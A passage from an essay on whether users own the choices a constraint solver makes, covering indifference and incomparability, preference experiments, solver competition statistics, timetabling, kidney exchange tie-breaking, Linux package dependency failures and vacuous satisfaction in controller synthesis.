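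One version of the objection does succeed. A solver may return "UNKNOWN" when it runs out of time, and a user in a hurry may then drop a requirement so that the solver can find a solution. If a faster solver would have met her original specification, and she would have preferred that result, then her solver's limits have determined something that matters to her by leading her to change the specification. The substitution test catches this only if she compares her result with what other solvers could have done with the original specification.

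### Better solutions forgone

If the manager would accept any of the 24 rotas but wants everybody to get a turn, her specification leaves out something that matters to her. Suppose she gives 10 points to each of the 18 rotas that use all three workers and 7 points to each of the other six. Her constraints guarantee her at least 7 points, and the solver's defaults determine whether she gets the other 3. In general, her specification guarantees her the lowest score in S, and the gap between the lowest and highest scores measures what she has left to the search. The whole optimization is hers if that gap is zero, but if it is large, she has set little more than a minimum standard.

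Some philosophers would say that the manager has no cause for complaint if 7 points is good enough. *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath 2024) contrasts Michael Slote's view that a rational person may settle for what is good enough with Herbert Simon's earlier idea that people do so to save mental effort. This difference affects ownership. If the manager cares only that a rota is good enough, she is indifferent among all 24. If she stops at "good enough" because writing more constraints is tedious, she still prefers the 18, and the solver determines whether she gets one of them.

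It can be sensible to leave a preference out. Sunstein points out that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick. If the manager cares less about getting one of the 18 rotas than about saving the minutes it would take to write that preference down, leaving it out is reasonable. But she has given up part of the optimization to save work, and if she gets Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben, she can't claim that her specification settled everything she cares about.

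### What she does not know about the solutions

Perhaps people are indifferent only because they don't know enough. Champagne quotes Descartes, who thought indifference showed "a defect in knowledge", and notes that Spinoza and Leibniz held similar views. The statistician Bruno de Finetti suggested that apparently equal cases differ in ways that are unknown to us or have no effect on what happens. On this view, someone could always tell the shopper at the soup shelf a fact that would give her a preference, such as that one can is slightly lighter.

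Champagne replies that such an interruption changes the decision it was supposed to explain. He adds that everyone decides with partial information, and that there is no standard for when to stop collecting more. The shopper is indifferent once the cans match exactly or she stops caring about the remaining differences.

This is a good defence of the claim that people really do pick, but ownership also requires that the user would remain indifferent after seeing what the solutions contain. Imagine that the program prints staff numbers instead of names. The manager sees 2-3-1-3 and 3-2-3-2 and says that either will do. Then she learns that number 1 is Ana, who is away on Wednesday. Her indifference was genuine, in Champagne's sense, while she had only the numbers, but the solver was settling something that mattered to her.

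A reasonable standard for whether two rotas tie is what the user could have learned about them before using one. If we demanded knowledge of everything that follows from a rota, hardly any two would ever tie. Suppose that Ben catches a cold on Thursday morning and the shop has to close. The manager now wishes that Ana had been on duty. But nobody could have known about the cold when the program ran, and nothing in the search made it more likely to put Ben on the day he fell ill, so the closure was bad luck and not something the solver selected. Ana's leave was different because it was already on record.

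### When two solutions do not compare

A user may also know everything relevant about two solutions, prefer neither, and still not be indifferent. Suppose the manager cares about continuity, because customers like familiar faces, and about fairness, because everyone should get a turn. Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben is better for continuity and Ana-Ben-Caro-Ana for fairness, and she doesn't know how to weigh one against the other. If asked which rota she prefers, she says "either", just as she would if she found them equally good.

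Philosophers separate the two cases with the *small-improvement test*. Let x be Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben and y be Ana-Ben-Caro-Ana, and let x⁺ be x with a free lunch for whoever is on duty, which the manager considers a small but definite improvement. If x and y are equally good, then x⁺, being better than x, must also be better than y, so the lunch should decide the matter. If she still can't say which of x⁺ and y she prefers, then x and y were not equally good to her. They were incomparable. (The improvement must be large enough for her to care about, or she may fail to react to it for that reason alone.)

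Incomparable solutions pass the substitution test. Suppose the program first gives the user x⁺, one update replaces it with y, and another replaces y with x. She has no complaint about either update, because she can't rank y against x⁺ or x. Yet she has lost the lunch, and x is worse than x⁺ by her own standards. If she had found y as good as x, she would have objected to the first update. If the specification had allowed only x and y, even comparing every pair of satisfying solutions would have turned up no complaint. Incomparable solutions therefore meet the indifference condition, but the ownership argument needs equally good solutions.

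Would it be irrational to let the solver decide anyway? Jitendranath calls an option *best* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better than it. The manager's two rotas are both maximal, but neither is best. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a person may rationally take any maximal option, and has suggested treating the unranked ones as if they were equally good. Jitendranath argues that this rule is not justified when preferences are incomplete, meaning that the person can't rank some of the options. He allows arbitrary picking only when preferences run in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a.

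Even if Sen is right, the manager doesn't own the optimization. His rule would show that she was rational to accept whatever the program returned. But continuity and fairness both matter to her, and she hasn't judged how they compare, so the order in which the program tried the names decided which of them she got. The workshop owner with two customers, by contrast, compared the schedules and judged them equal, and her specification reflects that judgment.

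### How often people cannot decide

A user who doesn't care about a question and a user who can't answer it write the same specification, because both leave the question out. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, reports an experiment at the University of St Andrews designed to distinguish indifference from indecision. Each of 273 subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four options in random order. The options came from a set of six, each a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. Subjects could select more than one option from a menu. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random for each subject and rewarded them from it.

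The payments gave subjects a reason to answer honestly. A subject who had selected everything on the menu received a random option from it and kept the whole cash allowance of £2.40. Someone who is indifferent between the options loses nothing by getting a random one. A subject who had selected only some options then chose one from the menu, and lost half the allowance if it wasn't among those selected earlier. In one version of the experiment, with 138 subjects, everyone had to select something each time. In the other, 135 subjects could also pay a small part of the allowance to put off a decision.

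When subjects facing two options had to answer, they selected both 16% of the time. When they could wait, they selected both 13.5% of the time and put off the decision 12% of the time. Across all menus, subjects selected everything in 8.5% of their answers when they had to answer and 6.9% when they could wait. Gerasimou takes this as evidence that people are more likely to select everything when they can't postpone a hard decision. If so, some of the people who say that anything will do would have said that they didn't know if they'd had the chance.

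Gerasimou then compared each subject's answers with three models. One describes a person who can rank every pair of options, with ties allowed, and takes the best. The other two describe people with incomplete preferences, who either take any option that nothing else beats or wait unless one option is at least as good as all the rest. Gerasimou (2026) reports in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that one of the models explained about 55% of subjects well. Complete preferences fit best for 33% of subjects and incomplete preferences for 22%. Incomplete preferences fit best for 16 of the 77 well-explained subjects in the version of the experiment where they had to answer, but for 44 of the 74 in the version where they could wait. Most of the well-explained subjects in both versions also seemed indifferent between at least two options.

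Real indifference therefore seems common, which supports the ownership argument, but indecision seems common too, and the two are easy to confuse if people can't say that they are undecided. We shouldn't rely too much on the exact shares, because the models left 45% of subjects unexplained, and only 15 of the 74 well-explained subjects who could wait fitted the same model in the first 25 decisions, the last 25 and all 50 together. Some may have been working out what they liked as they chose. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* tested rival explanations of why people mix their choices between options, and found that incomplete preferences accounted for a small share of cases compared with randomness in how people choose. Gift cards are also simpler than rotas, so I would expect a manager who must weigh fairness against continuity to be undecided more often than a student with two coffee vouchers,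 but these experiments can't show whether that is true.

### The people in the rota

So far the argument has involved only the user's preferences, but Caro's are different. She may need the money, and she would certainly complain if she learned that another correct program would have given her a shift.

Gerasimou gives an example of what can go wrong when indifferent people answer for others. Three residents vote on whether to plant trees or build a playground. One prefers the trees, and the other two have no preference. If each resident can vote for only one project, the two indifferent residents may both vote for the playground, which then wins. The resident who cared is worse off and nobody is better off. If residents can vote for both projects, the trees win. The manager's program goes wrong in the same way when it leaves Caro out, because a rota that includes her would have suited the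 manager just as well.

The ownership argument still holds for the manager, since everything that matters to her came from her specification. But it doesn't follow that all the optimization in the outcome is hers. Champagne mentions that firms pay to have their products placed where shoppers will notice them. The shopper who picks doesn't care which brand she takes, but the firms do, and one of them may get what it paid for without making her worse off. In the same way, the programmer who dislikes Caro can pursue his own aim when choosing among the solutions that meet the manager's specification, and the manager will never have a complaint. He has more room to do this when the specification leaves more open.

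Owning the optimization also doesn't clear the manager of blame. If she ought to care whether Caro gets any work, her indifference is a fault, and the rota reflects it accurately. The same kind of tie arises in kidney exchange, where software matches donors with patients, and the people affected have far more to lose.

### When the argument goes through

A user owns the whole optimization when all of the following hold:

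- The specification is her own, it covers the whole of what she cares about (the month, say, if she cares about the month), and she has not dropped a requirement to suit the solver.
- The solver's output satisfies the specification.
- Every satisfying solution is acceptable to her (S ⊆ A).
- She finds all the satisfying solutions equally good, so that a small improvement to any one of them would make her prefer it to the rest.
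- Her judgment would stay the same if she learned everything about the solutions that she could have found out beforehand.

The result is as neutral towards other people as it is towards the user only if each of them also finds the satisfying solutions equally good. If the user finds all the solutions acceptable but not equally good, the only part of the result that counts as her own is the guarantee that she will accept it.

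## Which tasks meet this condition, and how common are they?

Someone who only wants to know whether a thing exists can usually accept any example of it. Mathematics has many questions of this kind. Ronald Graham, for example, offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5.

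Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used SAT solvers to show that we can't. Their formula has one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue, and two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5 the clauses are

(x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅),

which require at least one red number and at least one blue one. The formula for the numbers up to 7,824 has 18,930 clauses, and a colouring exists that satisfies them all. Including 7,825 adds seven triples, and therefore 14 clauses, and then no colouring works.

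The formula for 7,824 has at least 2¹³³³ satisfying solutions. Only 6,492 of the numbers belong to any triple in that range, so each of the other 1,332 can have either colour, and swapping red and blue among the 6,492 gives another valid colouring. The solver's residual choice is therefore at least 1,333 bits, compared with 4.58 for the four-day rota. This choice does not matter to someone who wants to know how far the colouring can go, because any valid colouring answers the question, and a program can check it in about a second.

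At 7,825 the solver has no colouring to return, so the user gets a proof instead. Finding it took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, for which a formally verified program worked through a reconstructed proof in a million separate cases. The check used 2,608 days of processor time and confirmed the theorem, provided that the formula encodes the problem correctly. (Mathematicians can also formalize a theorem wrongly, and a checker will then confirm something they did not mean.)

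Any correct proof would have established the result, but a mathematician who wants to know *why* the colouring fails at 7,825 would prefer a short one she can follow. Heule and colleagues describe the proofs that SAT solvers produce as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". Whether a formula meets the indifference condition can therefore depend on whether the user wants only the verdict or also wants to understand it.

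### Counterexamples, permissions and puzzles

SAT solvers are also especially important in hardware verification, according to Heule and colleagues. An engineer describes a circuit and a property it should have, then asks the solver for an input that breaks the property. A satisfying solution is a counterexample, while "UNSATISFIABLE" means the property holds for every input the description covers. Programmers check software the same way.

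Suppose a program averages two whole numbers from 0 to 255 by adding them, halving the sum and rounding down. It stores the sum in eight bits, so 256 wraps round to 0, 257 to 1, and so on. The programmer asks a solver for two numbers whose computed average does not lie between them. The solver might return 200 and 100, whose sum of 300 wraps round to 44, giving an average of 22. It could have returned any of 32,640 ordered pairs, since the program fails whenever the sum exceeds 255. Each pair proves that the program is wrong, and the programmer can confirm this by running it once. If she also wants help finding the mistake, she may prefer 128 and 128, which give an average of 0 and make it easier to see that the sum wraps round at 256.

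Checking access rules is a similar task. A company might let employees read payroll files and let anyone on a project read the files in that project's folder. To find out whether an outsider can read payroll data, an administrator asks the solver for an allowed request for a payroll file from someone who is not an employee. If a project folder contains a payroll file, a request for it from a contractor on that project is a witness. Any witness shows that the rules let an outsider read payroll data. If the solver proves that no such request exists, outsiders cannot read it, as long as the administrator's description includes all the rules.

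Puzzles with a single solution meet the indifference condition for a different reason. The user has no second solution to prefer. Whoever sets the puzzle can check that a solution is unique by adding a clause that excludes it and running the solver again. If the solver returns "UNSATISFIABLE", there is no other solution.

In all these cases, as with the rota, the user can state the whole problem formally and a separate program can check the answer. The mathematician, the programmer and the administrator differ from the manager in how they use a solution. They need a yes, a no or a witness, and every satisfying solution is equally good evidence of a yes. Which satisfying rota the manager gets does matter, because three people have to work it.

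### A count of competition problems

No one keeps a register of the tasks that people give to constraint solvers, but the MiniZinc Challenge gives a rough indication of how many accept any satisfying solution. The Challenge is a yearly contest among solvers, using problems written in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems that many solvers support. MiniZinc's published table covers every problem the contest has used from 2008 to 2026. It shows whether each problem asks for any solution or for one that minimizes or maximizes something, and it classifies nearly all of them as real, puzzle or combinatorial problems. The totals below count each problem once, however many years it appeared.

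| Kind of problem | Problems | Asking for any solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84 | 7 | 8% |
| Puzzle | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Combinatorial | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 | – |
| All | 202 | 34 | 17% |

Two of the seven real problems are staff rotas, like the manager's. Other staff scheduling problems, such as one for physicians, have an objective. Since 2022, the contest has used no real problem for which any solution will do.

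MiniZinc (2026) encourages entrants to its solver contest to submit problems, and judges select which ones to use, so the contest's problems are not a sample of those solved in practice. Judges also award points for the quality of solutions to optimization problems. Such problems can therefore separate two solvers that both find an answer, which gives organisers a reason to favour them. Any solution was enough for six of the ten problems in 2008 and two of the 20 in 2026. Some of the six in 2008 had names such as "search_stress" and "slow_convergence", which suggest that they were tests of the solvers themselves.

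Satisfaction problems make up a much higher share of a rival contest, the XCSP3 Competition, named after the format it uses for describing constraint problems. *Proceedings of the XCSP3 Competition 2026* (Audemard, Lecoutre and Lonca, 2026) lists 16 satisfaction problems out of 31, or 52%. *Proceedings of the XCSP3 Competition 2022* (Audemard, Lecoutre and Lonca, 2022) lists 21 satisfaction problems and 19 optimization problems. The contest ranks solvers separately on each kind, so the organisers naturally choose roughly equal numbers. The 17% from MiniZinc therefore reflects how people run contests as much as how they use solvers.

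The difference between puzzles and real problems seems more reliable, because a similar difference appears in both contests. In the 2026 XCSP3 competition, the satisfaction problems include Killer Sudoku, dominoes and a magic hexagon, while exam timetabling, satellite observations and telecom scheduling are optimization problems. Some of the satisfaction problems originally had a preference among solutions. One is a railway puzzle whose aim is to rearrange wagons in as few moves as possible, but the competition's version fixes the number of moves in advance and accepts any valid sequence of that length.

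We also can't tell from these labels whether a user owns the optimization. A rota problem without an objective may come from a manager who has preferences and left them out. A user who states an objective can still own the whole optimization if the objective covers everything she cares about, the solver proves its answer optimal, and she finds any tied answers equally good. These conditions are demanding. On hard problems, a solver often runs out of time with a decent solution that it hasn't proved optimal, and then its search has settled something that matters to her.

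The table also counts types of problem rather than uses. An engineer may put thousands of yes-or-no questions about a single chip to a solver, while a university makes a few timetables a year. Tasks that meet the condition might be common if we counted every solver run, but they seem to be a small minority of the kinds of practical problem that people bring to constraint solvers. The evidence is too weak to support a precise figure.

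### When the requirements cannot all hold

Some problems are over-constrained because people want more than they can have. Meseguer, Bouhmala and colleagues (2003) point out in their survey, *Current Approaches for Solving Over-Constrained Problems*, that standard constraint satisfaction treats every constraint as mandatory, while many real problems include constraints that an acceptable solution could break. If the user makes those constraints mandatory, the problem often has no solution, but if she drops them, she gets poor solutions.

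Soft constraints let her keep such conditions without insisting on them. She must then say how much each condition matters and how to compare solutions that break different ones. The survey describes several ways of doing this, and they can lead to different answers.

Suppose Ana is on leave on Tuesday. Ben has a medical appointment that day, and Caro would like to work on Monday and have Tuesday off. Nobody is left for Tuesday, so the manager can't grant every request. She treats Ana's leave and the rule against working two days in a row as hard constraints, and makes the other three requests soft constraints. She gives Ben's appointment a weight of 3 and each of Caro's two requests a weight of 2.

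If Ben works on Tuesday, the manager can still put Caro on Monday, so she breaks only Ben's request, at a cost of 3. If Caro works on Tuesday, she can't work on Monday either. Both of her wishes fail, at a cost of 4. There are at least three ways to compare these rotas:

- The weighted method adds up the costs of the broken constraints and chooses the lowest total. Ben works on Tuesday and misses his appointment.
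- A special case, Max-CSP, gives all constraints the same weight and breaks as few as possible. Ben works on Tuesday again, since that breaks one request and the alternative breaks two.
- The fuzzy method, applied to constraints with priorities, looks only at the most important constraint that a rota breaks. Ben's request has a higher priority than either of Caro's, so Caro works on Tuesday.

A constraint hierarchy, which satisfies the more important constraints before the less important ones, also sends Caro in if Ben's appointment is on the higher level. None of the methods is wrong, but each reflects a different view of whether two small disappointments can outweigh a larger one, and the manager has to decide which view she holds. She may never have thought about it, and if she uses whichever method her software offers, its designers have made that decision for her.

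Soft constraints don't necessarily leave a single answer, either. Four rotas tie for the lowest total cost, and eight tie under the fuzzy method.

Preferences matter even when a user can satisfy all her hard constraints. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, give the example of a university timetable. Classroom sizes and opening hours are requirements, but the university may also prefer to use smaller rooms, and a teacher may prefer not to teach on Fridays. Rossi and colleagues say similar situations arise in most of the usual applications of constraints, including rostering, scheduling, resource allocation and vehicle routing. This is an expert judgment, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the MiniZinc table, in which a low share of real problems require only a satisfying solution. They also warn that stating all the soft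 constraints can be tedious or too difficult for the user.

### Timetablers find out what they want

Users must know their preferences before they can write them down. In *Interactively solving school timetabling problems using extensions of constraint programming*, Cambazard, Demazeau and colleagues (2005) report that timetabling offices often find their own objective hard to express. They attribute this to the confusion of making timetables by hand.

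Their own case was the École des Mines de Nantes, a French engineering school. A typical first-semester timetable had to fit 30 courses for 120 third-year students into seven weekly half-day slots. Each student chose a major and a minor from nine subjects, plus some free courses, and wanted to attend all of them. The planner at first asked for any timetable that met the requirements. When the problem proved over-constrained, the team changed the model to minimize the number of clashes. The planner had two aims, and their priority changed with the semester. Keeping as many combinations of major and minor as possible free of clashes mattered more in the first semester, and reducing clashes between individual courses mattered more in the second.

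The new system made the planner's work much easier by producing a timetable in a few minutes instead of a week. However, the original request was for any timetable that met the requirements, and nobody could have completed that task.

At the University of Ferrara, the official in charge of an engineering course set a hard constraint that all lessons follow fixed weekly patterns, so that any two courses would overlap either completely or not at all. Gavanelli explains in *University Timetabling in ECLiPSe* that this was often impossible because some professors also taught elsewhere and some courses were shared with other faculties. The program therefore let the official exempt certain courses from the patterns.

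Gavanelli wanted to make the timetable compact for students, who like to arrive late and leave early. Minimizing the number of gaps between lessons often produced exhausting days, because a day with a lesson in every slot has no gaps. He instead minimized the total distance between all pairs of lessons on the same day. Five one-hour lessons in a row have a total of 10 hours, because neighbouring lessons are no distance apart, the first and third are one hour apart, the first and fourth two hours, and so on. If three of the lessons take place on one morning and two on another, the total is only 1. He also subtracted 5 from the total for every free day, because he found by experiment that larger bonuses crowded lessons into a few very intensive days and smaller ones spread them over the whole week.

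Gavanelli chose the number 5 by looking at the timetables that different values produced, and it is a judgment about how students weigh a day off against a long day. He could have added the professors' preferences in the same way, but he didn't, because he would have had to choose the weights arbitrarily, and professors who did not get what they wanted would have criticized those weights. Professors could still state firm constraints, but the objective left out their other wishes, even though those wishes mattered to the people who had to use the timetable.

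### Plans that reach the goal at different costs

Researchers in automated planning treat a problem as solved when a plan reaches the goal, but most of their contests also reward better plans. The *Evaluation schema* for the 2008 contest run by ICAPS, the main conference in the field, allowed planners 30 minutes per problem. It scored each plan by comparing its quality with that of the best possible plan, regardless of how much of the time the planner used.

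*The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes three contests for classical planners, each corresponding to a different request from a user. In the optimal contest, a planner scores 1 for a plan of the lowest possible cost and 0 otherwise. In the satisficing contest, a plan of cost C scores C*/C, where C* is the cost of a good reference plan. In the agile contest, only speed counts. A planner scores 1 if it finds a plan within a second, and less the longer it takes, up to a limit of five minutes.

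In the example with the key, the plan in which Caro enters and Ana hands her the key has two actions, and the plan that passes the key through Ben has three. If every action counts equally, the longer plan scores 0 in the optimal contest and 2/3 in the satisficing contest. In the agile contest, both plans get the same score if the planners find them equally quickly. This is the only contest in which any plan is good enough, and organisers added it in 2014, sixteen years after the first competition.

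Practical problems often call for satisficing requests because good plans are harder to find than merely valid ones. One of the 2023 contest problems was to fit a quantum algorithm onto real quantum hardware. Planners could produce some layout relatively easily, but optimal or nearly optimal layouts remained difficult to find. A user who asks for any layout gets one sooner but leaves its quality to the planner. Taitler and colleagues say that their problems don't represent all possible planning tasks, so we can't use the contests to estimate how often users would accept this trade-off.

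### When one solution is not enough

Software testers use solvers to generate inputs for the programs they test. Any input that meets the program's stated conditions is a legitimate test, but testers want a set of inputs that differ in ways likely to expose mistakes. A solver that returns one acceptable input after another may not provide such a set.

A tester who doesn't know about the fault in the averaging program might ask a solver for pairs of numbers from 0 to 255. If the solver fills in the first number before the second and tries small values first, it returns (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on. In the first 256 tests, the first number is always 0, so the sum never exceeds 255 and the program gives the right average. The program first fails on test 512, the pair (1, 255). If the tester instead drew pairs at random, with each pair equally likely, almost half of them would expose the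 fault, and ten tests would miss it only about once in a thousand attempts.

She wanted a varied collection of inputs, but her specification covered only one input at a time. She could write a specification for a set of ten inputs and require them to differ, or she could use uniform sampling. The order of the search didn't matter to the programmer who asked directly for a counterexample, because she needed only one failing pair.

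### Equal numbers of transplants, different patients

In kidney exchange, the objective captures something important but still leaves a serious choice to the solver. Some patients have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. An exchange arranges cycles of swaps in which each patient receives a kidney from another patient's donor. Hospitals carry out all the transplants in a cycle at the same time so that no donor can withdraw after their own patient has received a kidney, which keeps the cycles short. Finding the largest set of transplants is computationally hard, and exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere use software for it.

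Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either swap gives two patients a kidney and leaves one without. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) note in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that the standard algorithm may return either solution, and that the choice "depends on details of the solver". The MiniZinc table lists kidney exchange as a maximization problem, so it is not among the 34 that accept any solution. But an exchange that maximizes only the number of transplants accepts any matching that achieves the maximum.

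Freedman and colleagues wanted people's moral views to break these ties. They first asked 100 online participants which patient characteristics an allocation policy should and should not consider. Eighty answers favoured considering age, 53 favoured health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 favoured general health. The next most popular characteristic, whether a patient had dependents, received only 18. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

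The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, each aged 30 or 70, drinking rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 participants saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should receive a kidney in each. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and was in remission from skin cancer in 6.4% of that patient's comparisons.

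To turn the answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ and predicts that a participant will prefer i to j with probability

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The most popular patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with a history of skin cancer scored about 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1/1.236, or about 81%, of participants would choose the first over the second.

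The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, treating all patients alike. It then solves the problem again, requiring at least Q matched patients and maximizing the sum of their scores. A matching with three patients therefore always beats one with two, whoever they are. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked participants to weigh different numbers of patients against one another.

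In 20 simulations of five years each, both algorithms matched about 61.7% of the patients. The original one matched each kind of patient at roughly that rate, because it didn't take age, drinking or cancer into account. The adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of the difference involved patients with blood type O or donors with type AB, who are the hardest to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results, so the ranking mattered far more than the exact numbers.

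Freedman and colleagues presented this as a demonstration. They did not recommend the weights for actual use, which they thought would need the involvement of patients, donors and doctors. But the results show how much an exchange leaves undecided when it specifies only the number of transplants. Two policies that save the same number of people can give some patients almost twice the chance of others. Even with the new weights, two patients with the same description still tie.

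An exchange could also reasonably decide that age and drinking should make no difference. Survey participants had to choose one of the two patients every time, so they had little opportunity to express that view about a particular pair. If all the patients have an equal claim, a lottery among the largest matchings would respect it. A solver that returns the first such matching it finds is not running a lottery and may favour patients near the start of the file, so those near the end would have good reason to object.

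## What happens when the specification leaves a requirement out?

A manager who forgets to write down Ana's day off may not notice the omission until Wednesday morning. Some omissions are harder to foresee because the requirement is so obvious that nobody thinks of it as one until a program violates it. For example, people who install a game expect their computer to still have a desktop afterwards.

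### Installing one program by removing others

Most Linux software comes in packages, which a program called a package manager installs, upgrades and removes. A package may depend on some packages and conflict with others. Treinen and Zacchiroli (2008), in *Solving Package Dependencies*, turn these relations into a SAT problem, with one variable for each package that is true if the computer has it. If p needs a, b and at least one of c and d, and a conflicts with e, the conditions are

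p → (a ∧ b ∧ (c ∨ d)) and ¬(a ∧ e),

where → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". To ask for p, the user adds the clause p.

Treinen and Zacchiroli call a set of packages healthy if every package in it has what it needs and no two of them conflict. By this definition, a computer with no packages is healthy. The formula doesn't require the solver to keep software that the user already has, so the solver may remove anything that the requested package doesn't need.

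That was no problem for their task, which was to help publishers of a Linux distribution, a complete system made of packages, find packages that no user could ever install. Any healthy set that contains a package proves that someone can install it, so any satisfying solution will do. A user running the result on her own computer has many more requirements, but the same formula leaves them out.

*A Modular Package Manager Architecture* (Abate, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2012) shows how much a solution that satisfies a request can differ from what the user wants. The researchers took a computer running an old release of Debian, a widely used distribution, made two later releases available to it, and asked for python-simpy, a small simulation library. The standard tool, apt-get, proposed to remove 414 packages, including the package manager itself. A second tool, aptitude, proposed to remove 18.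 A third failed immediately, and the researchers stopped a fourth after ten minutes.

The researchers told their own prototype to minimize removals first and other changes second. It chose an older version of python-simpy, and its solution added two packages and removed none. The other tools choose the latest version by default, a preference the user never expressed. When the researchers required the latest version too, their prototype had to remove 17 packages, only one fewer than aptitude.

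The prototype came out of Mancoosi, a European research project on upgrading software. Most package managers between 2005 and 2015 gave users no way to state such preferences, according to *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* (2020). Yet an upgrade problem that has any solution typically has "a huge number" of them, as Mancoosi (2011) put it, so the project designed a language in which users could say which is best. Mancoosi's *MISC 2010*, the page for a contest among solvers, describes two criteria:

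- "Paranoid" minimizes the number of packages removed, then the number changed.
- "Trendy" also minimizes removals first, then outdated packages, then recommended packages that are missing, then extra packages installed.

The solver uses each number only to break ties on the ones before it, so both criteria put the missing requirement, that software should stay where it is, ahead of everything except the request itself. They still left out other requirements. One of the best solutions in the 2010 contest paired version 0.4 of a program with the French manual for version 0.6, because no criterion required a program and its manual to match. Two years later, Mancoosi's *Changes with respect to the 2011 competition* announced that the organisers had dropped "trendy" and added two criteria, "basic user" and "full user".

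### The desktop that had to go

*It's Time More Linux Distros and DEs Become 'Linus-Proof'* (Prakash, 2021) describes how Linus Sebastian, who makes popular technology videos, installed the Linux distribution Pop!_OS in autumn 2021 and tried to add Steam, a program for buying and playing games. The graphical software shop failed to install Steam, so he typed the equivalent command into a terminal. APT, the package manager that Pop!_OS shares with Debian, listed what it would remove and warned him that the command was potentially harmful. He typed "Yes, do as I say!", which APT required before it would continue, and it removed his desktop environment.

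Jeremy Soller, an engineer at the company that makes Pop!_OS, explained that Steam is 32-bit software and that the 32-bit version of a package it needed had never reached the download server. To satisfy Steam's dependencies, APT had to go back to an older version of that package from Ubuntu, the distribution Pop!_OS is based on. Pop!_OS's own packages could not stay installed alongside the older version.

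In simplified form, let s stand for Steam, d for the desktop, u for Ubuntu's version of the package and v for the Pop!_OS version. The conditions are

s → u, d → v, ¬(u ∧ v), and s.

Steam requires u, u excludes v, and the desktop (d) requires v, so d is false in the only satisfying solution. The solver had no choice here, unlike with python-simpy, where other solutions removed nothing. Mancoosi's "paranoid" criterion would not have kept the desktop, because it only ranks solutions that fulfil the request, and the only one here lacks the desktop.

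The missing requirement was d itself. If we add it as a hard constraint, the problem has no solution, and the right answer is that Steam can't be installed until someone repairs the package. APT now gives that answer. Launchpad's *apt 2.3.12 source package in Debian* (2021), the changelog for the 17 November version, includes "Do not remove Essential/Protected due to dependencies". The developers also removed the prompt. A user who wants to remove essential packages must now add an option to the command, and GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package manager released, will no longer let you break everything* (2021) notes that the developers deliberately left this option out of the error message.

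The new specification is too strict for some users. In Debian's *Bug#1052133* (2023), Thorsten Glaser asked what had happened to the prompt, adding "I kinda need that". The reply directed him to the option in the manual. He sometimes accepts a system that most people would reject, so no single default can match what every user would accept.

### Making the condition false

Under the Mancoosi project's formal rules, a package that is already installed can satisfy a request to upgrade it without changing. Abate and colleagues point out that leaving everything alone is then a correct solution to an upgrade request, and the best one by the project's "paranoid" criterion.

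Conditional requirements in general can be met in this empty way, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the manager adds the rule that if Ana works on Tuesday, Ben must work on Wednesday. Of the 24 rotas, 20 satisfy the rule, and in 16 of those Ana doesn't work on Tuesday. Meeting a conditional specification by making its condition false is called *vacuous satisfaction*. It is harmless here because the manager doesn't mind Ana being off on Tuesday.

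It does harm when the user meant the condition as a description of the world and the solver can change it. This happens in reactive synthesis, where a program generates a controller, such as the software that steers a robot, from a statement of how the controller must respond to its surroundings. Few controllers can succeed whatever happens around them, so designers write specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, then the controller does its job".

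Suppose a delivery robot shares a narrow corridor with a cleaner. The designer assumes that the cleaner will keep getting through to the far end, and requires the robot to keep delivering parcels only if that assumption holds. The robot can meet this specification by parking across the corridor for good. The cleaner then never gets through, so the assumption is false and the robot doesn't have to deliver anything. A checker will confirm that the controller is correct even though no parcel ever arrives.

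In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck reported that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind, which succeed by actively preventing an assumption from holding. They added the requirement that the controller must always leave the environment able to keep its side of the bargain, and gave an algorithm that finds such controllers. The robot would then have to let the cleaner pass. (An assumption about the weather needs no such protection, because no robot can stop the rain.)

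Engineers verifying a circuit might check that every request eventually gets a reply. The check passes trivially if a mistake elsewhere prevents any request from ever arriving. The best-known figure for how often this happens comes from checking finished designs rather than generating controllers. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa wrote that typically 20% of formulas turned out to be trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also wrote that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

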